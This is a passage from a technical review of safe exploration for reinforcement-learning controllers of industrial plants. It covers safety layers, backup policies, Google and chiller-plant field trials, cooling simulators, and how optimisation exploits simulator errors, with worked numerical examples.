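SafeOpt also evaluates a controller setting by the result of a whole trial, so it does not check whether the plant can get back from each state along the way. A Gaussian process that predicted only BurnSim's immediate reward could allow the eighth increase with complete confidence. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adds the missing check with an algorithm that enters a state only if a safe way out exists. The algorithm was demonstrated on digital terrain maps with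 a simulated rover.

### Correcting a proposed action

The methods so far accept or reject an action. Another approach lets the learning controller propose anything and then makes the smallest change that satisfies the constraints. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, call this a safety layer. It assumes that a measured quantity c, such as a temperature, will change to approximately c + g·a after action a, where g lists the effect of each part of the action in the present state. If C is the upper limit, the corrected action is

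a* = a − λg, with λ = max(0, (g·a + c − C) / (g·g)).

Suppose the temperature is 25°C, the limit is 27°C, g = (2, 1) and the controller proposes a = (1, 1). The predicted temperature is 28°C, one degree above the limit. Since g·g = 5, λ is 0.2 and the corrected action is (0.6, 0.8), which lowers the prediction to 27°C. The first setting changes more because it has a greater effect on the temperature.

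The safety layer prevented every violation in ten training runs on each of four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay within boundaries. Dalal and colleagues left a gap before each boundary so that corrections could start early. The correction formula assumes that at most one constraint is active at a time and that an action's effects appear within a step or so. In BurnSim, a layer that only required the next reward to be at least −1 would allow the eighth increase.

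In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*, Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2021) use a program that plans several steps ahead and requires each plan to end in an invariant set, a region in which some sequence of actions can keep the plant indefinitely. The program guarantees that the expected number of unsafe states over T training steps is at most εT, for a tolerance ε that the designer chooses. With ε = 0.001, this bound allows about 105 unsafe readings a year in a plant that acts every five minutes. Pfrommer and colleagues avoided all violations during a million steps with a simulated quadrotor by shrinking the safe region slightly. However, their method requires a linear model of the plant that is known in advance.

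For most plants, that model has to come from data. Dalal and colleagues trained theirs on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, ending an episode whenever it broke a constraint. Collecting such data on a real plant would itself be dangerous. Safer data may not be adequate. When Dalal and colleagues held one random action constant through each episode, the model's prediction error fell, but the safety layer performed worse.

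Physical knowledge can reduce the need for exploratory data. In *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues used the heat balance of a data centre's server hall. Once the hall has settled, its temperature exceeds the supply-air temperature by a constant times the servers' power divided by the airflow. Logs from a safe controller are enough to fit the constant, because the equation specifies how each action affects the temperature. A neural network trained on the same logs predicted unsafe temperatures poorly, and became accurate only after training on data from random actions that had driven the hall into the unsafe region.

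They then used the EnergyPlus building simulator to compare several ways of keeping the hall below 32°C during 50 days of learning. The larger counts below are approximate because they were calculated from percentages in the paper.

| Method | Violations | Three quarters of violations were smaller than |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | About 500 | 14.5°C |
| Switch to full cooling after a violation | About 360 | 7.6°C |
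| Correction with a learned linear model | About 500 | 2.3°C |
| Correction with the settled heat balance | About 450 | 1.5°C |
| Correction that also models the change over time | 5 | 0.8°C |

The settled equation did poorly because the cooling equipment often takes longer than one 15-minute control period to respond. With a more realistic record of server activity, the best version had 18 violations, compared with 3,446 for the penalty. Wang and colleagues did not claim to eliminate violations, and suggested a standby cooling unit as a final safeguard. Their model treats the hot zone as having a uniform temperature, so a real hall with hot spots would be a harder test.

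### Safe starts, backup policies and large plants

All of these methods need to start from settings known to be safe, which a running plant can usually provide. But a new plant has no record of safe operation, and a setting that was safe in winter may not be safe in summer.

A reliable backup policy is harder to guarantee. The existing controller has worked in the states where it normally keeps the plant, but exploration will require it to work in others. In the deethanizer test described earlier, the ordinary temperature controller cut the steam to a very low level when an operator switched it back on in unusual conditions. Timing also matters. In the data-centre comparison, full cooling was a strong response, but the program switched to it only after the limit had been crossed, and three quarters of the violations still ranged up to 7.6°C.

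Estimates are least certain at the edge of the explored region, where the program has to decide whether to go further. Adding variables makes the problem harder. Most SafeOpt-type algorithms search a grid, and ten values for each of a chiller plant's 12 settings make a trillion combinations. Fiedler and colleagues offer a grid-free variant for problems of moderately high dimension. A more thorough approach, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, calculates the states from which the plant can still stay safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) notes that this computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Neural networks can approximate it for larger systems, but *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) considers them generally unsuitable for adapting during operation because they need a precise model and a lot of computing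 time.

The recovery-based method instead learns the plant's dynamics with a Gaussian process and uses the backup policy only when necessary. It does not need a full model to start, but still needs a backup controller and an invariant set.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires the constraints to hold in every one of a finite set of plausible models. For x = 1 and u = 1, the three chiller models that fitted the same logs in the first section predict a next excess of 0.7, 1.4 and 0 degrees. If the limit is 1.2 degrees, the method correctly rejects the action, because the true excess is 1.4. It would have accepted the action if the sample had contained only the two wrong models. The paper proves high-probability safety under regularity conditions, uses ensembles of neural networks for larger problems, and reports tests on robotic hardware.

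*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) again relies on a backup policy. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a cautious policy learned in a simulator or from existing data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the cautious policy takes over after that action. If the total is below a safety budget, SOOPER takes the action; otherwise, it uses the cautious policy. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, it would take the action if the estimate were 3 but not if it were 5. The estimate includes a penalty for model uncertainty, which shrinks as data accumulate, so SOOPER falls back on the cautious policy less often over time.

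In five repetitions on a real remote-controlled race car, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy and kept within the safety constraint throughout learning. This is stronger evidence than another simulation, but a car can return to the start after each run. A controller for a continuous plant would have to learn without such resets, which Wendl and colleagues list as an open problem. Their constraint also limits the expected cost of a run, not the worst outcome. If damage has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy that damages the plant in just under one run in a hundred satisfies the constraint. An operator of a gas turbine would need a much stricter limit. The proof also relies on known smoothness limits and a well-calibrated model, while the practical version estimates uncertainty from disagreement among neural networks.

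### Plants that change without warning

Chillers foul, sensors drift and maintenance crews replace parts, so a setting that was safe last year may be unsafe now. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) points out that standard safe methods assume that safe decisions remain safe, and proposes a version for changing environments.

More data do not fix this if the program weights old and new readings equally. In SOOPER's theory, for example, each new batch of data can only remove models from the plausible set. This is correct for a fixed plant, but if the plant changes, the program may already have ruled out the model that now fits.

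*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) makes the correlation between readings depend on time as well as on the settings. If the correlation with the first reading in the chiller example falls by a tenth over a month, the pessimistic margin drops from 5 to about 1.0 at the original setpoint and from 0.65 to −0.9 at 1 degree. The engineer would then have to measure again at the original setpoint before going further.

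This works when the plant changes gradually, at roughly the assumed speed. If a valve sticks overnight, the plant changes suddenly, but the Gaussian process still has a narrow confidence band based on yesterday's readings. The program can detect the fault only from new measurements, and by then it may already have taken an action that was safe yesterday but no longer is. The existing limits on temperature, pressure and vibration therefore have to stay in force, with interlocks that don't depend on the learned model.

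## What has exploration on running plants shown?

Google and its partners have published two trials in which a learning controller explored on a large cooling plant in daily use. Neither paper reports damage to equipment. Such trials are rare. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review by Wang and Hong, in which only 11 per cent of studies had tested their controller in a real building. The 2026 paper adds that researchers usually train controllers in simulators because exploring in an occupied building is costly.

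### Google's server floor, 2018

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, by Lazic, Lu and colleagues, reports the first trial, which took place on one floor of a large data centre. Dozens of air handling units cool the floor by blowing hot air from the servers over pipes of cold water. Each unit has two controls, fan speed and water valve opening. The controller had to keep air temperature and pressure near their targets while using little fan power and water. It could not affect the heat from the servers or the temperature of the incoming water.

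Until then, each unit had its own PID controller, a standard device that reacts to the present error, the accumulated error and the rate of change. The learning controller began with a model that predicted no change at all, whatever the action. To collect data, it moved every fan and valve in a random walk, with a new step every 30 seconds:

u' = u + v, cut off at u_min and u_max,

where u is the present setting and v is a random number between −Δ and Δ. The limits u_min and u_max came from the floor's operating history. The limit Δ on each step protected the fans and valves, because large sudden changes can wear them out. For a floor with no history, Lazic and colleagues suggest starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually.

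Away from the range limits, a setting typically drifts about Δ√(n/3) from its starting point in n steps. It drifts about 2Δ in six minutes and 5Δ in about 38 minutes, so the record contains both small quick changes and large slow ones. Each unit's setting also changes independently of the other units and of the temperature, which gives the data persistence of excitation. This independence probably also makes exploration safer, since dozens of fans are unlikely to drift to their lowest speed together.

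This rule limits the actions but does not predict their results, so it is a much simpler safeguard than a safety function. In the published peer reviews of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (NIPS 2018), one reviewer asked whether the team had also monitored temperatures at critical points during exploration.

Exploration lasted only three hours, or 360 steps. That was enough partly because the model was small for such a large floor. It was linear, used the last five steps of data, and linked each sensor only to nearby units. The layout repeats from row to row, so units in the same position relative to their sensors shared parameters, and every step supplied many examples of the same relationship. Lazic and colleagues expected a neural network to need more than a few hours of exploration.

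### Three models on the same floor

To test whether the random walk was worthwhile, the team trained three models on different data and used each to control the floor for about a day. The cost in the table combines fan power and water use in arbitrary units.

| Model | Training data | Average cost, all data | Average cost, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 hours of random exploration | 115.9 | 110.2 |
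| 2 | A week of logs from the PID controllers | 116.6 | 117.9 |
| 3 | 3 hours of control without exploratory actions | 139.9 | 140.4 |

On all the data, Models 1 and 2 look equally good. But a controller can save energy by missing its target, and Model 2 had the largest steady-state errors. The matched comparison therefore includes only the times and units at which both temperature and pressure were close to target (within 0.25°C for temperature). This left 86 per cent of the data for Model 1, 77 per cent for Model 2 and 88 per cent for Model 3. On these data, running the plant with Model 2 cost 7 per cent more than with Model 1, and running it with Model 3 cost 27 per cent more.

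Model 2 had 56 times as much training data as either of the others, but the PID controllers had kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water. A model can fit such logs by learning that fixed difference instead of the valve's effect, just as the model x' = 0.7x fitted the logs of the small chiller plant in the first section.

The data for Model 3 came from a controller that always took the action that would be best if its current model were correct. Its settings varied more than those in the logs, but it never chose a setting to improve the model. If the model in such a controller underestimates a valve's effect, the controller may never move the valve far enough to reveal the error. Earlier theoretical work had shown that this method can settle permanently on a wrong model.

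The three days differed in difficulty. About 75 per cent of Model 3's matched data came from periods with incoming water above 20.5°C, compared with 38 per cent for Model 1 and 35 per cent for Model 2. After a reviewer asked about this difference, Lazic and colleagues also divided the data into four combinations of water temperature and server load, and Model 1 had the lowest cost in all four. Reweighting their figures for Models 2 and 3 to Model 1's mix of conditions gives costs of 118.0 and 137.1, so warm water explains only about 3 points of the 30-point cost difference between Models 1 and 3.

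A single day per model is still a short test. The readings within a day depend on one another, and nobody repeated the days to see how much the costs vary by chance. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) calculated that they would have to test a new cooling controller in a hotel for about four weeks to measure a 10 per cent saving to within half its size, with 68 per cent confidence. A 5 per cent saving would take about four months. Their method uses the daily energy of a whole building, which is harder to compare than matched readings from a server floor. Even so, the 7 per cent gap between Models 1 and 2 is much less certain than the 27 per cent gap between Models 1 and 3.

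The comparison with the old PID controllers has similar limits. The learned controller used the same kind of temperature target as the PID controllers and ran for one day, while they ran for a week. Its average matched cost was 116.7, compared with 142.2 for the PID controllers. The PID controllers had the lower matched cost when the water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded, at 95.3 against 106.4. The learned controller's monetary cost was 94 per cent of theirs, or 91 per cent when it controlled the air temperature beside the servers directly. Lazic and colleagues concluded that their approach could save about 9 per cent of the floor's cooling costs, but that a precise figure would need longer experiments.

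The exploration took three hours, whereas engineers typically need weeks to set up and test the cooling control of a new data-centre floor, according to Lazic and colleagues.

### Two commercial chiller plants

The second trial, published in 2022, lasted much longer than the first. Luo and colleagues used their learned controller to run the chiller plants themselves, at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They had no high-fidelity simulator, so the controller had to learn from less than a year of logs and about 300 new records a day. The facility managers expected it to match the old controller within a few weeks.

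Many settings hardly changed in the logs. Neural networks trained on these logs predicted energy use well, but from the state alone, without using the actions. An ordinary test of prediction error could not reveal this, because the actions in the test data varied just as little.

The team found the fault by taking a recorded state, changing one setting and checking how the prediction changed. For instance, they changed the number of running chillers from two to one at a low cooling load. Engineers knew that this should reduce energy use, and the logs contained enough cases to estimate by how much. The predictions of early networks did not change at all. The team eventually combined a few dozen such relationships into one score, which became the main test for whether to deploy a new model.

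To improve the score, they reduced the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and gave each group of predictions only the inputs relevant to it. They accepted that this sometimes made the ordinary prediction error worse. The networks still could not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, so the team stopped training on the old logs and used only data collected while the learned controller was running, even though they had about ten times as many records from the old program.

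### Choosing when to explore

The controller used an ensemble of ten neural networks with the same structure. Each network started from different random weights and received the training data in a different order. Because the networks' predictions tend to spread out more when an action is unfamiliar, the controller used their standard deviation as its measure of uncertainty.

For each candidate action, the controller added one standard deviation to the average prediction for every reading with an upper limit, and dropped the action if any result exceeded its limit. It then compared the predicted energy use of the remaining actions. On 95 per cent of steps, it added one standard deviation to each energy prediction and took the action with the lowest result. On the other 5 per cent, it subtracted the standard deviation instead and drew an action at random, favouring those with low results.

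The next table shows an invented case in which the water temperature must stay at or below 7.0°C.

| Action | Predicted temperature (°C) | Temperature plus uncertainty | Predicted power (kW) | Power when not exploring | Power when exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.4 ± 0.2 | 6.6 | 400 ± 5 | 405 | 395 |
| B | 6.5 ± 0.3 | 6.8 | 395 ± 30 | 425 | 365 |
| C | 6.8 ± 0.4 | 7.2: dropped | 370 ± 20 | – | – |

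The controller normally takes action A, whose power use is well known. When it explores, it is more likely to choose B, which might use much less power. Action C has the lowest predicted power, but the controller never takes it because the temperature might exceed the limit. At five-minute steps, the 5 per cent rule gives about 14 exploratory actions in a full day of control.

This is safer than plain ε-greedy exploration, but the filter depends on the networks' accuracy. If a setting never moved in the training data, all ten networks may miss its effect. Their predictions would then be similar, and the small standard deviation would understate the uncertainty. The tests on individual settings therefore mattered for safety as well as saving energy.

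The programs could enforce the 59 constraints on actions exactly. Enforcing the 24 constraints on readings depended on predictions, and the building managers allowed small violations of them. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, which was too short for decisions about switching chillers. A chiller could not turn on and off more than once every two hours, so stopping one too early could leave the building short of cooling for a long time. The team therefore used hand-written rules to choose the number of chillers, and the networks chose the other settings.

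### Savings and constraint violations

At each site, the learned controller and the old rule program alternated daily for three months. The team discarded the first two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other.

This is stronger evidence than the one-day tests on Google's server floor, because both controllers faced nearly the same weather many times. The saving over a whole year is less certain. The trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the savings were smaller when the weather was hot and the load high. A controller has fewer choices when the chillers are near full capacity. But Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at an average plant, because engineers had tuned the old program before these trials.

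The savings also grew during the trial. More data may have improved the networks, but the team was fixing software at the same time and the weather was getting cooler, so they could not tell which of these caused the increase.

Both controllers violated some of the constraints on readings. In the trial that Luo and colleagues chart, the learned controller met each constraint most of the time, about as often as the old program did. Some limits had been too tight for either controller to meet, and the team relaxed these with Trane. Other constraints contradicted one another and left no permitted action. The evidence therefore suggests that exploration involved violations but did not make them noticeably more common.

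Some of the savings came from a better balance between the cooling towers and the chillers. The old program held the condenser water at a fixed temperature. The learned controller often made this water colder, which used more power in the towers but saved more in the chillers.

The controller also learned to correct for a faulty sensor. A chiller's own sensor read about 1.1°C higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe, where the water could be no warmer than 7.2°C. The controller therefore set the chiller to 8.3°C, and the main sensor showed 7.2°C. This saved energy, but if a technician corrected the chiller's sensor overnight, the same setpoint would produce water 1.1°C above the limit until the controller adapted.

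### The cost of having no simulator

Luo and colleagues made many changes to a basic learning algorithm, including the special network structure, the rules for chillers and the choice of training data, but they cannot say how much any of them helped. Measuring the effect of one change would have required running two versions of the controller on the plant for long enough to cover different weather, and three months was too short for this. Other engineers who want to copy the system therefore have little guidance on which parts they need.

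Luo and colleagues also had no reliable way to evaluate a new version before it controlled the plant. Their tests of individual settings could catch a network that ignored the pumps, but not a policy whose choices each seemed reasonable but together led to a bad result two hours later. A simulator could have exposed such a policy if it modelled the relevant equipment correctly. They suggest using simulation to check future model changes.

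### Cooling control in 2025 and 2026

More recent projects have mostly tried to avoid deliberate exploration on the plant. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller entirely on operating logs and then used it in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The operator first let it control 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, then 6, and finally all of them. Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, the team observed no violations of the temperature limits. The ratio of cooling energy to server energy was 14 to 21 per cent lower than under PID control.

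Logs from PID controllers are usually too narrow to learn from, so Zhan and colleagues made up for some of the missing data with physical knowledge. Their network connects each cooling unit only to the sensors it affects. It also learns to predict forwards and backwards in time, and training penalises any mismatch between the two, because the laws of physics work in both directions. A further penalty keeps the policy close to actions in the logs.

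Model 2 on Google's floor, trained only on logs, had also worked, although it cost more to run than the model trained on exploration data. A cooling controller can therefore be useful without exploration. Zhan and colleagues did not explore in the same rooms, so their trial cannot show how much more energy exploration would have saved.

The researchers built a small test room to compare methods, because the operator of the commercial data centre would not tolerate any safety violation. The room had 22 servers and one cooling unit, and they ran each method there for six hours at each of three server loads. Two of the competing learning methods used less energy but broke the temperature limit. A test room like this shows how real equipment behaves and limits the harm from mistakes, but with only one cooling unit it cannot show how eleven of them interact.

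Other projects start from the existing controller's behaviour. The reinforcement learning controller in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) ran the heating and cooling of an occupied house. It first learned to imitate the old controller and then improved gradually in operation, without random exploration. A fixed rule blocked any setpoint below 17°C. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller trained in a simulator because learning online could cause overheating or breach service requirements.

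Ali and colleagues were not permitted to explore in their hotel. They first built a simulator from the hotel's logs, but abandoned it because it did not reliably reproduce the effects of the valves. Their current design updates the policy every night from recorded operation and keeps it close to the version already in service. Since 19 September 2026, an earlier, fixed version has calculated valve positions for 104 units without applying them, so engineers can check for unreasonable advice at no risk to the guests. They cannot tell from this whether following the advice would save energy, which Ali and colleagues say only a trial with active control can settle.

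### Why cooling plants tolerated exploration

Google's server floor and the two chiller plants responded slowly, recovered from small errors and had an existing controller ready to take over.

The air takes minutes to respond fully to a new fan speed or water temperature, and the controllers took readings every 30 seconds or every five minutes, so the software and the staff had time to react. But in BurnSim, the turbine could pass the point of recovery between readings.

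Recovery was possible because servers give off almost the same heat even when a controller's mistake makes the air slightly warmer. Warmer air also loses more heat to the cold water, so the temperature settles at a new level instead of rising without limit, and more cooling brings it back down. A chemical reactor that produces its own heat can keep getting hotter, because most reactions speed up as the temperature rises.

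Suppose a reactor runs at 80°C and releases 100 kW of heat, which doubles with every 10°C rise. The cooling system removes 10 kW for every degree above 70°C.

| Temperature | Heat released (kW) | Heat removed (kW) | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80°C | 100 | 100 | Stays steady |
| 85°C | 141 | 150 | Cools back towards 80°C |
| 90°C | 200 | 200 | Balanced, but any further rise continues |
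| 95°C | 283 | 250 | Heats up faster and faster |

An exploratory action that warms this reactor by 5 degrees does no lasting harm, but one that warms it by 15 degrees starts a runaway. Stronger cooling raises the temperature at which a runaway starts, but a runaway remains possible while there is plenty of material left to react. Data from the 5-degree rise are little help in predicting the runaway, because the reactor returns to normal by itself after the smaller rise.

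The existing controllers served as a fallback. At the chiller plants, the building operator had to switch the learned controller on and could switch it off at any time. The system also returned to the old program automatically if a violation exceeded a set tolerance, and a person then had to approve the return to learned control. This automatic switch happens after a limit has been crossed. That is acceptable when the water is slightly above its target temperature for a few minutes, but a turbine or reactor may by then be in a supercritical state.

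Even in these plants, the teams restricted what the controllers could try. Lazic and colleagues kept fans and valves within ranges taken from past operation, and Luo and colleagues let hand-written rules set the number of chillers. Their results support exploration in a slow plant where errors can be reversed, within limits engineers already understand. Before exploring on a turbine or a reactor, an operator would have to show that every exploratory action leaves enough time and enough cooling or control power to return to normal.

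## What can go wrong when exploration runs in a simulator?

A simulated turbine can fail thousands of times with no loss except computer time. But a policy that relies on an error in the simulator becomes dangerous when it starts to control the real plant.

### What a simulator makes possible

In a simulator, a controller can learn from failures as well as from safe operation. It could let the reactor from the previous section run away in a hundred ways and record how fast the temperature rises each time. Engineers can also simulate faults that nobody would cause on purpose in a real plant, such as a valve sticking during a heat wave or a pump failing at full load. According to Anzalone, policies trained over a range of operating conditions lose less performance than classical controllers when the equipment degrades.

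Luo and colleagues could not measure how much each part of their chiller controller helped. A simulator allows fair comparisons because engineers can reset it and start two versions from the same saved state, with the same weather. They can also run many copies at once. Hein and colleagues say a simulator can usually supply enough data for statistically significant results.

### DeepMind's cooling simulator

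*Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulator that DeepMind built for this kind of training. COMSOL, a commercial physics program, calculates how water and heat move through the pipes. To save time, it treats each long pipe as a line instead of computing the flow in three dimensions. Separate equations describe the chillers, pumps and cooling towers. At each step, the simulator takes the temperature and flow at a chiller's inlet, calculates the outlet temperature, and returns the water to the pipe model at that temperature.

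The equation for a cooling tower can be written as

T_out = T_in − (T_in − T_wb)(1 − exp(−k · p^m · f^n)).

T_in and T_out are the temperatures of the water entering and leaving the tower, and p and f are the pump and fan speeds. T_wb is the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature water can reach by evaporation. Engineers fit k, m and n to measurements. If water enters at 35°C, with a wet-bulb temperature of 20°C and k · p^m · f^n equal to 1, it leaves at 25.5°C.

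Each simulator step takes about 10 seconds to compute and covers five minutes of operation, so simulating a year takes about 12 days. On its harder test task, DeepMind used 100 parallel actors for each learning algorithm. If each actor ran its own copy of the simulator at full speed, the 100 copies would simulate a combined year of operation in about three hours. The paper still lists speed as a limitation because other simulators used for reinforcement learning are much faster.

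DeepMind compared the equations with data from a large cooling facility in the United States. The calculated water flow matched the measurements well for different numbers of chillers, fans and pumps. The chiller equation reproduced the trends in power use, but needed tuning for a precise match. In the complete simulator, adding chillers or towers lowered the water temperature, and hotter weather raised the chillers' power use. The simulator also reproduced the change from one chiller being more efficient at low load to two at high load.

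These checks mostly changed one thing at a time, but a controller exploring the full task can change eight settings together. The chiller equation also assumes steady operation, so it is less reliable just after a chiller starts or stops, and exploration makes starts and stops more frequent. The paper says its checks are not exhaustive and leaves transferring a policy to a real facility for future work.

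### How optimisation finds simulator errors

Suppose 100 policies would perform equally well on the plant, but the simulator's estimate of each one's performance has a random error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 per cent. An engineer who picks the policy with the best simulated performance will usually pick one with a large error in its favour. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of 100 averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the chosen policy looks about 12.5 per cent better than it is.

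| Equally good policies compared | Average overestimate of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 16.2% |
| 10,000 | 19.3% |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. It occurs even when the simulator has no bias on average, and a longer search makes it worse. In the chiller trials described earlier, the learned controller saved 9 and 13 per cent, so a 12.5 per cent error could account for an entire apparent saving.

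The same errors can hide a better policy. If one of the 100 policies were 5 per cent better than the rest, it would rank first only about one time in twelve. The errors also reduce safety margins. Suppose the simulator misjudges each policy's peak water temperature by 0.5°C (one standard deviation), and the engineer picks the policy with the lowest predicted peak from 100 whose real peaks are the same. The real peak will then be about 1.25°C higher than predicted, on average.

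Similar policies tend to share errors, which makes the overestimate smaller than in the table. But a learning algorithm goes beyond choosing from a fixed list and keeps changing the policy in whatever direction raises the simulated score, even if the improvement comes from a mistake in the model. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) recounts a hypothesis from 2010 that the best solutions in simulation often rely on poorly simulated phenomena. The chiller model that Guo and Barooah criticised could be exploited in this way because it puts no upper limit on the heat the condenser can transfer. A controller trained on it to save pumping energy might learn to run the plant with very little condenser water.

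Rerunning the winning policy in the same simulator shows whether it won because of favourable weather, but doesn't expose the simulator's own error, which is present in every run. A second simulator built on different assumptions is a better check, although both may omit the same effect. Training on many randomised versions of a simulator also helps. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that optimising over a limited number of versions overestimates performance on average, and the 2021 review reports that this bias shrinks as the number grows. This result assumes that the real system comes from the same distribution as the simulated versions.

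Before deciding whether to use the winner, engineers can also lower its estimated score. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, shows that the best correction depends on whether the goal is to choose the best option or to estimate how good it is. Engineers need that estimate to justify deployment.

### Robots that learned to slide along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) compared nine navigation models in a simulator and on a real robot. Each model had trained in simulation for 500 million steps to reach a given point using camera images. The researchers scanned a laboratory room with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles and imported the scans into the Habitat simulator. Each model then attempted the same 45 runs in the real room and its simulated copy. The real runs took 40.5 hours in total, and the simulated ones took less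 than a minute.

In the original version of one simulator, a robot that hit a wall slid along it, as characters do in many video games. Some policies learned to slide around obstacles. The simulator measured each step as a straight line from start to end, so the recorded path could cut through a wall and be shorter than any route the robot could take. The real robot had bump sensors that stopped it on contact, so policies that relied on sliding failed.

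To measure how well simulated results predict real ones, Kadian and colleagues calculated the correlation between the models' simulated and real scores. A correlation of 1 means the scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. They used both the success rate and a path score, which also rewards short routes. They then tried sliding on and off with 11 levels of random movement error, and found the highest correlation with no sliding and no movement error.

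| Measure | Original simulator | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation, path score | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of models in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

In the original simulator, almost every model succeeded nearly every time, while their real success rates varied widely. Three of the models show how sliding distorted the path score:

| Model | Original simulator | Without sliding | Real robot |
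|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera, trained without sliding | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Colour camera, trained with sliding | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Depth estimated from colour images, trained with sliding | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

The three scored almost equally in the original simulator, although the first was clearly better on the robot. With sliding turned off, the first also led in simulation, but the third scored worse than it should have.

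The tuned correlations may be somewhat optimistic, because Kadian and colleagues chose the simulator settings using the same nine models and real runs. The best setting had no movement error, although real robots never move perfectly. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of this error, based on measurements of the robot, may not have matched the test conditions. A more detailed simulator is therefore not always a better predictor. *Rethinking Sim2Real* likewise found that adding fidelity did not help in navigation tests with three robots.

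### What a high correlation leaves out

Results from more recent robot simulators correlate highly with real results on some tasks. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for success rates across three tasks. *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 for general manipulation, but only 0.74 when all its tasks are included. Success rates can also be similar when the robot behaves differently. When the task was to put a spoon into a bowl, the policy succeeded in 100 per cent of real attempts and 80 per cent of simulated ones, but in different ways.

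Correlation can also be unstable when policies have similar real success rates, and it does not directly test whether the simulator ranks them correctly (*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, 2026). *SimFoundry* (2026) therefore also reports a measure of ranking mistakes. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real score between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all policies.

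Suppose three policies have real success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. If the simulator's ranking swaps only the top two, the measure is 0.07. If it ranks the worst policy first and keeps the other two in order, the measure rises to 0.57. The second mistake would matter much more to someone choosing a policy.

For a plant, ranking policies correctly by average score is not enough if the ranking misses rare damage. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that two policies with the same success rate can differ greatly in robustness, and that some kinds of failure are much more serious than others. Measuring the correlation between simulated and real scores also requires running every policy in the real world. Kadian and colleagues could let their robot bump into cardboard boxes up to 40 times in a run, but an operator could not try nine unproven policies on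 a gas turbine to check the simulator's ranking.

### The calibration problem

Engineers usually calibrate a plant simulator on records of normal operation. Exploration takes the simulated plant into unusual states, where few or no measurements exist to check the predictions. A simulator can therefore fit all the available data closely and still be wrong in the states to which the learning algorithm assigns the highest value.

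Suppose a cooling-tower fan uses 100 kW at full speed and its power is proportional to the cube of its speed. The logs cover only speeds between 50 and 60 per cent, and an analyst fits a straight line through the two ends of that range.

| Fan speed | True power (kW) | Simulated power (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 55% | 16.6 | 17.1 |
| 60% | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| 80% | 51.2 | 39.8 |
| 100% | 100.0 | 58.0 |

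Within the logged range, the error is at most about 0.5 kW. Suppose increasing the fan speed from 60 to 100 per cent would save 60 kW in the chillers. According to the simulator, the fan needs only 36.4 kW more, so the plant saves 23.6 kW. In reality, the fan needs 78.4 kW more, so the plant loses 18.4 kW. A controller trained in this simulator would run the fan at full speed.

A common test of a simulator is to replay recorded actions in it and measure how far its states depart from the recorded ones. Aljalbout and colleagues describe this as a useful check that takes few resources, but it covers only the states that the recorded policy visited. The straight-line fan model would pass it easily. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) adds that, for systems with randomness, more accurate predictions do not necessarily lead to a policy that performs better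 in the real world.

The main way to address this problem is to build physical laws into the simulator. DeepMind's simulator uses a cube law for fan power, with a single coefficient. Fitted to any of the readings in the fan example, that law correctly gives 100 kW at full speed. The simulator's tower equation also gives plausible results outside the logged range. In the earlier example, doubling k · p^m · f^n from 1 to 2 lowers the outgoing water temperature from 25.5 to 22.0°C, but no fan speed can bring it below the wet-bulb temperature of 20°C.

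A law extrapolates well only while its assumptions hold. For example, DeepMind's simulator relates pump speed to water flow using a law that assumes the valve position and pipe resistance stay constant. If an exploring controller closes a valve or scale builds up in the pipes, the law can be wrong even at an ordinary pump speed. Similarly, a reactor's heat balance fails to predict a runaway if it omits a side reaction that starts at 95°C.

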